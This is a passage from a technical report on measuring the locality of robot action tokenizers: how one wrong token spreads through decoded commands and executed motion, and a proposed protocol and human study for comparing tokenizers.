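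The main objection to drawing replacements from the policy is that the score then depends on the policy as well as the tokenizer. For example, suppose confusing codes A and B changes one timestep, while confusing A and C changes all sixteen equally. A policy that only mistakes A for B would give the tokenizer a score of 1 effective timestep, and one that only mistakes A for C would give it 16, although the decoder is the same. More training or a different random seed could also change the score. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies on each of two fixed tokenizers, and success on the Square task ranged from 44.0% to 58.3% with one and from 44.3% to 61.0% with the other. Policies that differ this much in success probably differ in their mistakes too.

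This dependence makes the score nearly useless for choosing a tokenizer before training a policy. A direct effect measured with a fixed replacement rule is suitable for that choice, provided the test chunks are also the same. The dependence is a reason to use the score when investigating a particular robot, because the errors that matter then are the ones that robot's policy makes. Reports of any score that uses policy-drawn replacements or regenerated tokens should name the policy, its training checkpoint, its sampling method and the tokenizer.

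## From decoded commands to executed motion

All the scores so far describe decoded commands. With delta actions, the hand's position depends on the sum of every command up to that moment, so a token that changes one command can displace the hand long afterwards. Even a token that changes all sixteen commands may leave the hand where it would have been, if the changes cancel out. The joints, the controller and the objects the robot touches also alter the motion.

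### Adding up delta actions

Suppose a wrong binned token in the running example moves the hand 1 millimetre too far along x at timestep 8. If the arm follows its commands exactly, the hand stays 1 millimetre off until something corrects it. The token has 1 effective timestep if we score commands, but 9 if we score positions within the chunk (timesteps 8 to 16).

Cosine coefficients behave differently. If changing coefficient k adds a wave of amplitude A to the commands, the hand's offset after n timesteps is

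x_n = A Σ cos(π(2t − 1)k / 32) = A sin(πkn / 16) / (2 sin(πk / 32))

where the sum runs from t = 1 to n. This formula and the other figures under this heading are this report's calculations. After all 16 commands the numerator is sin(πk), or zero, which is why these waves leave the final position unchanged. After 8 commands, wave 1 has made only its positive contributions, and the offset is A / (2 sin(π/32)), or about 5.1 times the amplitude.

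The table gives offsets in millimetres for changes with an amplitude of 1 millimetre.

| What changes | Offset after 8 commands | Largest offset in the chunk | Offset after 16 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned token, timestep 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Binned token, timestep 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant coefficient | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Wave 1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Wave 2 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Wave 3 | −1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

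With an execution horizon of eight, the robot discards the half of wave 1 that would have brought the hand back. Whether the same coefficient error has a temporary or lasting effect can therefore depend on the execution horizon.

The ranking of tokenizers by locality can also change when influence is measured on positions instead of commands. On commands, binned tokens average 1 effective timestep and single cosine coefficients average 11.3. On positions within a fully executed chunk, the averages are 8.5 and 10.4. If the recording continues through a second chunk whose commands stay the same, the averages become 24.5 and 11.3, which makes binned tokens less local than cosine coefficients.

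A binned value and a cosine coefficient with the same step size have the same gain on commands, but their squared position changes are equal only on average over the sixteen tokens of a dimension. In the cosine code, the constant coefficient accounts for 69% of the total squared position change, whereas the most influential binned token, at timestep 1, accounts for 12%. Rounding the constant coefficient more finely than the others would therefore reduce position errors the most.

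When spline tokens encode delta actions, changing one control point leaves a lasting offset in the hand's position, because the control point's hump never goes negative. In the running example, raising the fourth control point by 0.1 displaces the hand by 0.3. *SMILE* (Park, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the commands and fits the spline to the resulting path. Its decoder recovers the translation commands by subtracting each point on the path from the next. Raising a middle control point then shifts the path only temporarily. If the ends are clamped, only the last control point changes where the chunk finishes. The models in *SMILE* predict the control points as continuous numbers, but a tokenizer could also encode a spline fitted to the path.

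### Which pose a delta action starts from

The calculations above assume that each delta starts where the previous one ended. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step-wise delta. A chunk-wise delta instead gives every target relative to the robot's pose at the start of the chunk. A wrong chunk-wise value at timestep 8 displaces only that timestep's target, as a wrong absolute command would.

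Feng and colleagues prove that step-wise deltas can amplify the combined size of a chunk's prediction errors by a factor of about (2k + 1)/π, where k is the number of commands in the chunk. For 16 commands the factor is 10.5, compared with 1 for chunk-wise deltas and absolute commands. On a physical arm, policies with chunk-wise deltas did better than those with step-wise deltas on all three tasks, by around 10% on average. They also beat absolute commands on average, by 8 to 15 points depending on the type of policy and whether it commanded the hand or the joints. These policies output continuous numbers rather than tokens, so the results concern only the meaning of the commands.

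The controller can introduce a further difference. The robot simulator *ManiSkill2* (2023) has one kind of delta controller that starts from the hand's current pose and another that starts from the previous target. The choice matters because an arm rarely reaches its target before the next command arrives. Suppose the arm covers half the remaining distance in each timestep, and a wrong token adds 10 millimetres to the command at timestep 8. By this report's calculation, the hand's position changes as follows, in millimetres:

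| Command type | Timestep 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, or chunk-wise delta | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Delta from the previous target | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Delta from the current pose | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When each delta is applied to the arm's current pose, any part of the movement that the arm fails to complete is lost. *SPACE* (2026), a paper on learning from several kinds of robot, describes how these shortfalls add up over successive steps. Summing the predicted deltas into absolute targets avoids the accumulation but doesn't remove all of the tracking error.

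The positive and negative parts of a cosine wave also fail to cancel fully if the arm falls short by different proportions during the chunk. If the arm completes 90% of each movement in the first half and 80% in the second, perhaps because it has picked something up, a change in wave 1 leaves a final offset of about half the change's amplitude. A command that hits its limit partway through the wave would have a similar effect.

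### Drift in a replay test

Dong and colleagues measured how encoding errors accumulate without a policy. They encoded demonstrations from LIBERO, decoded the tokens and replayed the commands without feedback. The original commands succeeded every time. With FAST, the drift was about 40 millimetres per episode and 90% of replays succeeded. With ActionCodec2, the drift stayed below 5 millimetres and 97% succeeded. None of the other chunk tokenizers exceeded 80%.

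Rounding the constant coefficient could produce much of FAST's drift. The rounding error can be half a level, which shifts every command in a 16-step chunk by up to 0.0125. The largest translation that LIBERO allows in one step is 50 millimetres along each axis. If that corresponds to 1 on the normalized scale, the error is at most 0.6 millimetres per command but 10 millimetres per chunk. Four such chunks with errors in the same direction would account for 40 millimetres. (This is this report's estimate, not an analysis by Dong and colleagues.)

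ActionCodec2 limits drift by feeding the accumulated error back into the encoder. The tokens stand for fixed movements called primitives. Before choosing each primitive, the encoder works out where the decoder has got to so far and compares that with the demonstration's next position. It then picks the primitive that best closes the gap. Dong and colleagues give an example with three movements of 3.4 millimetres, primitives spaced 10 millimetres apart and a tolerance of 5 millimetres:

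| True position | Decoded position, each movement rounded separately | Error | Decoded position, with feedback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 | 10 | −3.2 |
| 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 | 10 | 0.2 |

Without feedback, zero is the nearest primitive at every step, so the decoded hand never moves. Feedback lets the second primitive correct the error left by the first. The primitives only need to cover the movement possible in one step, plus the remaining error. For an arm moving at up to 1.2 metres per second with 15 commands per second, 17 primitives per axis are enough, whereas binning absolute positions across a 4-metre workspace with the same tolerance would take 400.

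The replay test measures encoding error and doesn't show what happens when a policy gets one token wrong. The encoder selected the later primitives to correct its own earlier errors. If a policy outputs a 10-millimetre movement where the encoder would output zero, and the later tokens stay the same, the hand remains 10 millimetres off and outside the tolerance.

Dong and colleagues also built a second-order version, in which each primitive changes the velocity. One wrong primitive at timestep 8 would change all nine remaining commands, and the position error would grow with each one. Even so, this version had slightly higher policy success than the first-order one on LIBERO (97.3% vs. 96.9%) and clearly higher success on LIBERO-Plus (77.7% vs. 71.8%), so the reach of a single wrong token evidently didn't decide which version worked better.

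Replay success also doesn't predict how well a policy will do. On LIBERO, policies using ActionCodec reached 95.1%, and those using a version of OAT with about as many tokens as ActionCodec2 reached 96.4%. Both scored higher than policies using FAST, which reached 92.8%, even though their replays were worse. New camera images probably let a policy correct drift that a blind replay can't.

### One hand coordinate moves several joints

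Many policies command the position and orientation of the hand, but the motors turn joints. Inverse kinematics finds joint angles that put the hand in a given pose. A simulated controller in *SILO* (2026), a paper on cable routing, uses it to convert the desired hand pose into joint targets. Changing only the hand's commanded x position therefore usually changes several joint targets.

To move its hand 10 millimetres further from the shoulder in a straight line, a flat arm with two 40-centimetre links has to straighten its elbow and turn its shoulder to keep the hand on the line. By this report's calculations, the elbow turns by 2.0 degrees and the shoulder by 1.0 if the elbow starts at a right angle, but they turn by 11.6 and 5.8 degrees if the elbow starts only 20 degrees from straight. The dimension spread is 1 for the command and about 1.5 for the joints in both postures, but the joints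 move almost six times as far when the arm is nearly straight.

In the approximation of Feng and colleagues, an error's spread over joints multiplies its spread over time. One wrong step-wise delta at timestep 8 changes only 1 of the 112 commands, but on a seven-joint arm it can change all seven joint targets at nine timesteps, or 63 targets. A policy that commands joint angles directly avoids inverse kinematics, but one wrong joint angle usually shifts several coordinates of the hand.

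A seven-joint arm can hold the same hand pose with many different combinations of joint angles, as *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) notes for the Franka Panda. The solver in *SILO* starts its search from the current angles, so two runs that bring the hand to the same place by different routes may end with the elbow in different places. A cosine change that cancels at the hand may therefore not cancel at the joints.

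Other controllers compute torques without solving for joint angles. The one in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first finds a force that would pull the hand towards its target:

F = K_p e − K_d ẋ

Here e is the difference between the desired and current pose, ẋ is the hand's velocity, and K_p and K_d set the stiffness and damping. The controller then converts the force into joint torques, τ = JᵀF, where the Jacobian J describes how each joint moves the hand. An error in one hand coordinate produces torque at every joint that can move the hand in that direction. This controller updates the torques 500 times a second and receives 10 commands a second, so one wrong command affects about 50 torque updates.

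### What cuts a change short, spreads it or amplifies it

The execution horizon limits which commands take effect, and the best setting depends on the type of command. Feng and colleagues trained policies on 60-step chunks lasting two seconds and varied how many commands the robot executed. Chunk-wise delta policies worked best with shorter horizons than absolute policies did, so the later comparisons used 30 commands for delta and 60 for absolute. They attribute the difference to delta actions being more sensitive to drift.

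When a robot executes fewer commands, it also gets new camera images sooner. On a harder version of LIBERO's object tasks, Dong and colleagues found that shortening the horizon from 20 to 10 raised success from 83.8% to 90.0% with ActionCodec and from 72.0% to 77.8% with X-Tokenizer. With FAST, it made almost no difference (70.2% and 70.6%).

A robot can receive feedback even within a chunk. Dong and colleagues trained a version of their policy to read the robot's measured state after every action. In simulated tasks with heavier objects and stiffer joints, it succeeded in 79.0% of trials, compared with 64.7% for a version without this feedback. When the arm fell short of its target, the policy increased the remaining commands. Such corrections could also shorten the effect of a wrong token, though the experiment didn't test that.

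When chunks overlap, a change in one can affect the next. When NAT, the tokenizer of Jawaid and colleagues, starts a new chunk from the commands still running, a wrong token that has altered those commands also affects the motion that follows. If a robot instead averaged two overlapping predictions equally, a 10-millimetre change in only one of them would shrink to 5 millimetres.

Controllers may also smooth the commands. *controller eqns*, a documentation page for the robot control library perls2, describes interpolators that fill in the motion between one goal and the next. With absolute commands, changing the goal at timestep 8 then alters both the motion towards that goal and the motion from it to the goal at timestep 9.

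Contact can hide a change in a command or make it matter more. If the hand is pressing on a table, a command to go 5 millimetres lower hardly moves it but increases the force, so a score based on position would show almost no effect. But near a grasp, a few millimetres can determine whether the fingers close on the handle or beside it.

*RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing between trained policies, disturbed a policy that puts a lid on a box, either by a small amount throughout the task or by a larger amount only while the robot was aligning the lid. The two disturbances had similar average prediction errors, but over 50 paired trials from identical starting positions, the one during alignment lowered success more. A local error at a critical moment can therefore do more harm than a similar amount of error spread over the whole motion.

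### Measuring the motion with paired rollouts

A rollout is one run of a policy on a task. To measure a token's effect on the motion, this report suggests comparing two simulated rollouts that are identical up to the changed token.

1. Reset the simulator to a chosen initial state and run the policy with a fixed random seed. Store the tokens, random numbers and commands, as well as the joint angles and hand pose at every moment.
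2. Reset to the same state and replay the stored commands up to the chosen chunk.
3. Replace one token, decode the chunk and execute the usual number of commands.
4. Continue either with the stored commands or with new predictions from the policy.
5. Subtract the first run's joint angles and hand positions from the second run's at each moment.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 without replacing the token.

In step 4, running the stored commands shows how the controller and contact affect the change, while running new predictions adds the policy's response. If the policy also regenerates the later tokens of the altered chunk, the result is the total effect on the motion and should be labeled separately. Each random number should be tied to a chunk and token position. Otherwise, one extra token in a FAST chunk would shift every later draw, even with the same seed.

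The control pair in step 6 should show no difference. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) used such controls in a benchmark that changes the scene, the robot or the instruction during a task. Of 293 runs with no change, 283 matched the original exactly and 290 had the same outcome for every instruction. Restoring a saved simulator state caused errors of up to 1 centimetre, so every run replayed its actions from the initial reset in a fresh process. If LIBERO's largest step corresponds to 1 on the normalized scale, moving a token by one bin changes a command by about 0.4 millimetres, and a 1-centimetre error would be 25 times as large.

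Fixing the simulator isn't enough if the policy is random. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, found that uncontrolled randomness in the policy made its actions unrepeatable, and that setting the same seed at the start of both runs solved the problem. Their results also show that an average success rate can hide changes in individual runs. Under one change of camera angle, the success rate stayed the same, although 8 of the 80 paired runs changed outcome, four from success to failure and four from failure to success.

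The analyst should choose when to replace a token without looking at whether the run succeeds. Pakdamansavoji uses a rule based on the undisturbed run, such as the first moment when the gripper comes within 6 centimetres of the object. Replacing tokens both at that moment and in free motion would show how much contact matters.

The differences from step 5 form a table of timesteps by joints or hand coordinates, so the earlier scores apply. But if an offset lasts, the number of effective timesteps grows with the length of the recording. For example, the single binned error at timestep 8 gives 9 effective timesteps over one chunk and 25 over two. The largest displacement, the final displacement and the time until the hand returns to within tolerance are easier to interpret. If one run grasps the object and the other misses it, the paths may separate by tens of centimetres, so the motion before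 the policy's next prediction needs a separate score.

On a physical robot, no two runs start from exactly the same state. Several pairs of runs with no token changed would show how much the motion varies by itself, and a token's effect would have to be larger than that variation to be detected.

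## A common protocol for comparing tokenizers

Two analysts who separately used the procedures above to score tokenizers would rarely get comparable scores, because their data, chunk lengths and test changes would differ. The protocol below is this report's proposal for removing those differences. Its calculations are also the report's own unless the text names a source.

### What to hold fixed

The same tokenizer can score differently on different data. Dong and colleagues counted how many timesteps each ActionCodec2 token fills, which is the closest published figure to a distribution of reach. The share of tokens that filled more than one timestep was 25% on the recordings used to fit the tokenizer and 40% on held-out recordings. The ranking of two tokenizers can also change. When Yang and colleagues fitted tokenizers on one part of LIBERO and tested them on another, the DCT's reconstruction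 error was 23% to 42% lower than PCA's with 7 or 14 tokens, but PCA had the lower error with 21 or 28. All tokenizers in a comparison should therefore encode the same held-out chunks, and those that need training should be trained on the same recordings.

Chunks should have the same duration in seconds and the same control rate, since 20 timesteps last one second at 20 commands per second but four seconds at 5. The best rate to use is that of the original recordings. In one test by Jawaid and colleagues, the success rate on LIBERO's long tasks was 76.6% with recordings at their native rates and 70.6% after resampling to 30 commands per second.

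The commands must be all absolute or all delta, and the analyst should convert them to physical units before comparing them. FAST takes commands scaled by the dataset's quantiles, whereas ActionCodec2 takes them in metres and radians.

Reconstruction accuracy is the hardest property to match. Jawaid and colleagues gave FAST and four learned tokenizers the same training data, the same vocabulary size and about 28 tokens per chunk, but the mean error on LIBERO's arm commands still ranged from 0.0095 for FAST to 0.031 for OAT. If accuracy isn't matched, readers can mistake a difference in accuracy for a difference in locality. For example, a spline with five control points has both a longer reach and a larger error than one with eight.

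Most tokenizers have a setting that trades accuracy against length, such as FAST's multiplier, the number of control points or the tolerance in ActionCodec2. The analyst can score each tokenizer at several settings and interpolate to a common error. Small command errors can add up to a large drift, so position error should also match across tokenizers.

Another rule is to give every tokenizer the same number of bits. Chen and colleagues gave each of their 22 learned tokenizers eight tokens per chunk, with 128 possible codes per token, for a total of 56 bits. Binning uses 448 bits for the same chunk. Equal bits don't guarantee equal accuracy, so researchers should report the bit count but not use it to match tokenizers.

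### What counts as the same change

The analyst must also choose how much to change each token. The table shows the effect of this choice for one action dimension of the running example. Binned values and control points have 256 levels between −1 and 1, and the cosine coefficient's levels are 0.1 apart, as in FAST. "Total change" is the square root of the summed squared changes.

| Token | Total change from one level | Reach of that change (threshold 0.01) | Reach when the total is 0.1 (threshold 0.01) | Reach when the total is 0.1 (threshold 0.03) |
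|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned value | 0.008 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle control point | 0.009 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Constant cosine coefficient | 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

**Equal token steps** move every token by the same number of levels, as Yang and colleagues do. This rule favours tokenizers with fine levels. One step in the cosine code changes the motion about 13 times as much as one step in the binned code, so much of the difference in reach comes from rounding. With a multiplier of 128 instead of 10, a cosine level would be as small as a bin, but FAST would then have fewer zeros to compress. The rule also depends on how well the motion fills the tokenizer's range. In Jawaid and colleagues' tests, the Meta-World commands filled only about a fifth of the range, so one level was about five times as large relative to the motion. Learned codebooks can't use this rule if their numbering is arbitrary.

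With **equal decoded size**, the analyst adjusts the token change until the commands change by an agreed total, such as 0.1. This makes it easier to compare where the effect falls, but it favours tokenizers with a high gain. If a tokenizer resists small token errors, the analyst makes larger changes to its tokens, so the comparison doesn't reflect that strength. The choice of threshold still affects the result, as the last two columns of the table show.

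A learned token can't change by an arbitrary amount, so the analyst has to search its vocabulary for replacements that produce a change of about the right size. For OAT, which has eight tokens and 1,000 codes, testing every single-token replacement in a chunk takes 7,992 decodings. If no replacement comes close to the target, the analyst excludes the trial from the score but should report how often this happens.

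**Equal probability** uses replacements that a policy is equally likely to generate by mistake. Matching the probability per token favours long codes. With a 1% chance of error per token, 68% of chunks with 112 binned tokens contain at least one error, compared with 8% of chunks with eight learned tokens. Matching the probability per chunk corrects for this, but favours the tokenizer that the chosen policy has learned best.

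It also depends on how the policy picks its tokens. When Jawaid and colleagues always took the most likely token, the mean squared error in the actions was 0.034 with NAT and 0.040 with FAST+. When they sampled tokens from the policy's probabilities, the order reversed, with 0.087 for NAT and 0.062 for FAST+. For tokenizers that can encode one motion in several ways, such as those in *TOAST*, the analyst should also ignore replacements that leave the decoded motion unchanged.

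This report would use equal decoded size to compare tokenizers and equal probability per chunk to study a particular robot. For tokenizers with a linear decoder, this choice affects reach but not effective timesteps, because scaling a change doesn't alter the share of it that falls on each timestep.

### Adjusting for compression

A tokenizer with few tokens can't be as local as binning, because each token has to cover more of the motion. If each of the T × D commands responds to at least one of K tokens, then

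average number of commands touched per token ≥ TD / K

For one dimension of 16 timesteps and eight tokens, this floor is 2 commands per token. The cubic spline's eight control points affect an average of 6.75 commands each (54/8), about 3.4 times the floor. In a cosine code that keeps eight coefficients, each coefficient affects all 16 commands, 8 times the floor. Binning uses 16 tokens, so both its floor and its score are 1.

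The ratio to the floor is also the average number of tokens that can change a given command. An engineer tracing one faulty command would have to check one binned token, an average of 3.4 control points, or eight cosine coefficients.

Strong compression doesn't necessarily raise this ratio. In the first-order version of ActionCodec2, exactly one token sets each dimension at each timestep, so the ratio for delta commands is 1, provided the replacement covers the same places. Dong and colleagues report that enlarging the vocabulary from 1,024 to 16,384 entries lowers the token rate from 16.3 to 10.6 per second. At 105 commands per second, the average token then covers 9.9 commands instead of 6.4, but each command still depends on only one token.

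The floor applies to the count of touched commands, not to effective timesteps. A token that changes one command by 1 and the next by 0.1 touches two commands but has only 1.02 effective timesteps, so dividing effective timesteps by the floor could give a ratio below 1. The count is also a problem with neural decoders, because if every OAT token changes every command at least slightly, the ratio is 8 however concentrated the effects are. Counting only changes above a threshold solves this, as it does for reach, but the floor is then no longer a strict limit.

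### Checks with known answers

Before scoring a learned tokenizer, the analyst should run the same software on tokenizers with known scores. The values below are for the running example. The spline has eight control points per dimension, and the cosine code keeps the eight lowest-frequency coefficients per dimension.

| Average over tokens | Binning | Cubic spline | Cosine code |
|---|---|---|---|
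| Tokens per chunk | 112 | 56 | 56 |
| Commands touched | 1 | 6.75 | 16 |
| Reach (total change 0.1, threshold 0.01) | 1 | 4.5 | 14 |
| Effective timesteps, commands | 1 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| Effective timesteps, positions | 8.5 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Dimension spread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain per unit of token value | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |

The position row assumes that each delta action starts where the last one ended and that the robot executes the whole chunk. All the values assume that no command reaches its limit, so the test should start from motion near the middle of the range.

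If binning returns 16 effective timesteps for commands, the software has probably averaged the maps before scoring them. Individual control points should range from 1.2 to 4.6, and the constant cosine coefficient should return 16. Tests should also include a dummy token that the decoder ignores, which the software should report as inactive, and a FAST replacement of the wrong length, which it should record as a decoding failure.

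### What to report

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Data, chunk duration, control rate, type of command, reconstruction error, tokens and bits per chunk, replacement rule |
| Reach | At two or more physical thresholds, in timesteps, in seconds and as a share of the chunk, plus the ratio to the compression floor |
| Effective timesteps | Average within chunks, and the ratio of the pooled score to it |
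| Dimension spread | Pose and gripper separately, with the scaling used |
| Gain | Or the total decoded change, if token numbers have no order |
| Inactive tokens | Share of token positions without a measurable effect |
| Decoding failures | Share of replacements that fail, and what the decoder does then |
| Direct and total effect | Both, with the policy, checkpoint and sampling method for the total effect |
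| Commands and positions | A separate score for each |
| Distribution | Scores for every token position, with 95% confidence intervals |

Inactive tokens are different from unused codes. *FASTer* lists how many entries of each codebook the encoder uses, and VQ-VLA's tokenizer uses all 256. But a token position can use its whole codebook and still have hardly any effect on the decoded motion.

*Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* lists padding, truncation, rejection and constrained decoding as possible fixes for decoding failures, and notes that each changes the interface between policy and tokenizer. A score for FAST with padding may therefore not hold for FAST with rejection.

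Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole episodes, because neighbouring chunks from one demonstration resemble each other. The analyst should draw the same episodes for both tokenizers and compute the difference each time. Resampling episodes doesn't capture variation between training runs, as the results of Yang and colleagues illustrate. Their 95% intervals for the success rate of PCA minus that of the DCT were −10.7 to −1.8 points in one run and −9.3 to −1.3 in another, but −1.8 to +7.1 in a third. Judging the design of a learned tokenizer by its score therefore requires several training runs.

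### One number or a profile

A single number is easy to report beside success rate and reconstruction error, and researchers are more likely to use it than a table of ten items. If everyone uses the same number, it also stops researchers from publishing only the items that make their tokenizer look good.

However, a single combined score would obscure differences in the calibration table. Binning is three times as local as the spline on commands, but the two are practically equal on positions, and gain doesn't distinguish them. Combining these results would require weighting them, and the right weights depend on the purpose. Someone tracing a faulty command needs the score for commands, while someone worried about a collision needs the one for positions.

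Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tokenizers in general and recommend evaluating reconstruction, predictability and decoder stability separately. The case for a profile seems stronger. If a summary table can include only one locality score, we suggest the average effective timesteps for commands at equal decoded size, with the number of tokens per chunk beside it.

### How a tokenizer could game the score

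A training loss can reward locality directly. ReAT, the tokenizer of Zhan and colleagues, already penalizes the temporal spread of its corrections, although it doesn't assign tokens to particular timesteps. Such a penalty may be useful, but optimizing for the score alone could improve it without making the tokens easier to inspect.

A designer can lower the average reach by adding weak tokens. Suppose eight tokens each affect all 16 timesteps, and the designer adds 92 that each change one command very slightly. The unweighted average falls from 16 to 2.2 effective timesteps, but the original eight still control nearly all the motion. Listing the score and effect size for each token position shows that the added tokens caused the drop.

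A decoder could also let each token change only one command, but use the other tokens in the chunk to choose which one. Every map would then score 1, yet nobody could tell from the token alone when it acts. The ratio of pooled to average scores would reveal this. Tokens might have small, local effects individually but large ones in combination, which only the test of token pairs would reveal. Shortening the chunk also improves the score, since a token in a five-timestep chunk can't affect a sixth timestep. A low direct effect doesn't mean much if the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk whenever one token changes.

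Even an accurate low score doesn't guarantee that people will understand a token. A learned code might set all seven dimensions at one timestep, yet people couldn't tell the direction of movement from its number. The constant cosine coefficient for left–right position affects the whole chunk, but "shift everything slightly to the left" is easy to understand. Whether locality helps people understand tokens is an empirical question.

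### A study with people

The study would test whether people predict a robot's motion better when its tokens are more local. Existing tokenizers don't suit this test because they differ in many other ways. A family of cosine codes avoids this problem. Each code divides each dimension's 16 timesteps into blocks of equal length and applies the cosine transform within each block. Blocks of one timestep give binning, and a single block of 16 gives the full transform.

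| Block length | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effective timesteps | 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 6 | 11.3 |

The five codes differ only in the shape of each token's influence. All have 16 tokens per dimension and a gain of 1, and with the same rounding step they have nearly the same rounding error.

The study would randomly assign participants to block lengths of 1, 4 or 16. Each participant would first study 40 examples, each showing a token change and the motion before and after it. They would then see 40 new changes, each with the original motion, and choose the resulting motion from four animations. All four would differ from the original by the same total amount, so that participants couldn't just pick the one that changed most. Asking which timesteps change would be a bad test because the answer for the constant coefficient is always "all of them".

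A second task would reverse the question by having participants watch a faulty motion and pick the token most responsible from a short list. This is closer to what an engineer does after a failure. The main study should use absolute commands, so that a local change in the commands stays mostly local in the motion. Repeating the study with delta actions could show whether any advantage remains when position errors persist.

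If one code led to 60% correct answers and another to 75%, detecting the difference would take about 152 independent answers per group (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Answers from the same person aren't independent, so if each person gave 40 answers with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the study would need about 19 people per group. Estimates from a pilot should replace these guesses, and the researchers should register their analysis before collecting the main data.

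The most local code may not be the easiest to work with. People may think of motion in strokes rather than single commands, so blocks of four could be easier than blocks of one. Another group of participants should be given a preview of the decoded motion. If this group did equally well with every code, locality would matter little for predicting motion wherever engineers have such a tool. Local tokens could still help with the reverse task of finding the token behind a fault, because a preview doesn't identify that token.

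### Which tokenizers can take the test today

Measuring direct effects requires only a working encoder and decoder, and several such pairs are public. The entries for OAT, ActionCodec, ActionCodec2 and X-Tokenizer follow Dong and colleagues. The BEAST entry comes from Zhou and colleagues, the FAST entry from Pertsch and colleagues, and the NAT entry from Jawaid and colleagues.

| Tokenizer | What is available | Main obstacle |
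|---|---|---|
| Binning | Needs only a few lines of code | None |
| BEAST | Code, with no training needed | None |
| FAST and FAST+ | A pretrained version and a function to refit it | Replacements of different lengths |
| OAT | Code, but no pretrained version | Needs training on each dataset |
| ActionCodec | Versions trained on LIBERO, BridgeData and DROID | Fixed accuracy |
| ActionCodec2 | Pretrained versions with tolerances of 1, 5 and 10 mm | Fitted at 15 commands per second |
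| X-Tokenizer | Code and pretrained weights | Needs fine-tuning on each dataset |
| NAT | A pretrained 14-token version | Chunks of exactly 32 timesteps |

A comparison on one-second LIBERO chunks, which have 20 timesteps, looks feasible now. An analyst could fit FAST to the data, train OAT on it, and choose a suitable number of control points for BEAST. ActionCodec also uses 20 timesteps, and its accuracy is fixed, so the others could be set to match its reconstruction error. Binning would serve mainly as a check, because matching that error would require coarser bins than are usual in practice.

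NAT needs a separate comparison with longer chunks, since its 32 timesteps last 1.6 seconds on LIBERO. The analyst has to resample ActionCodec2's decoded actions from 15 to 20 commands per second. Interpolation can spread a change to neighbouring timesteps, so the analyst should score the actions before and after resampling.

The test takes little computing time. Jawaid and colleagues report that NAT decodes in about 3 milliseconds. Testing ten replacements for each of its 14 tokens in 1,000 chunks would take 140,000 decodings, or about seven minutes even if they were run one at a time.

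Total effects take much more compute to measure because each tokenizer needs a separate policy. Dong and colleagues provide a usable method, in which they fine-tune the same released model, G0.5, with each tokenizer for 10,000 steps on LIBERO, using identical training settings. Their results also show why the token budgets have to match. With OAT's default of eight tokens per chunk, the policy succeeded in 91.0% of trials, 5.4 percentage points less than with the matched budget mentioned earlier.
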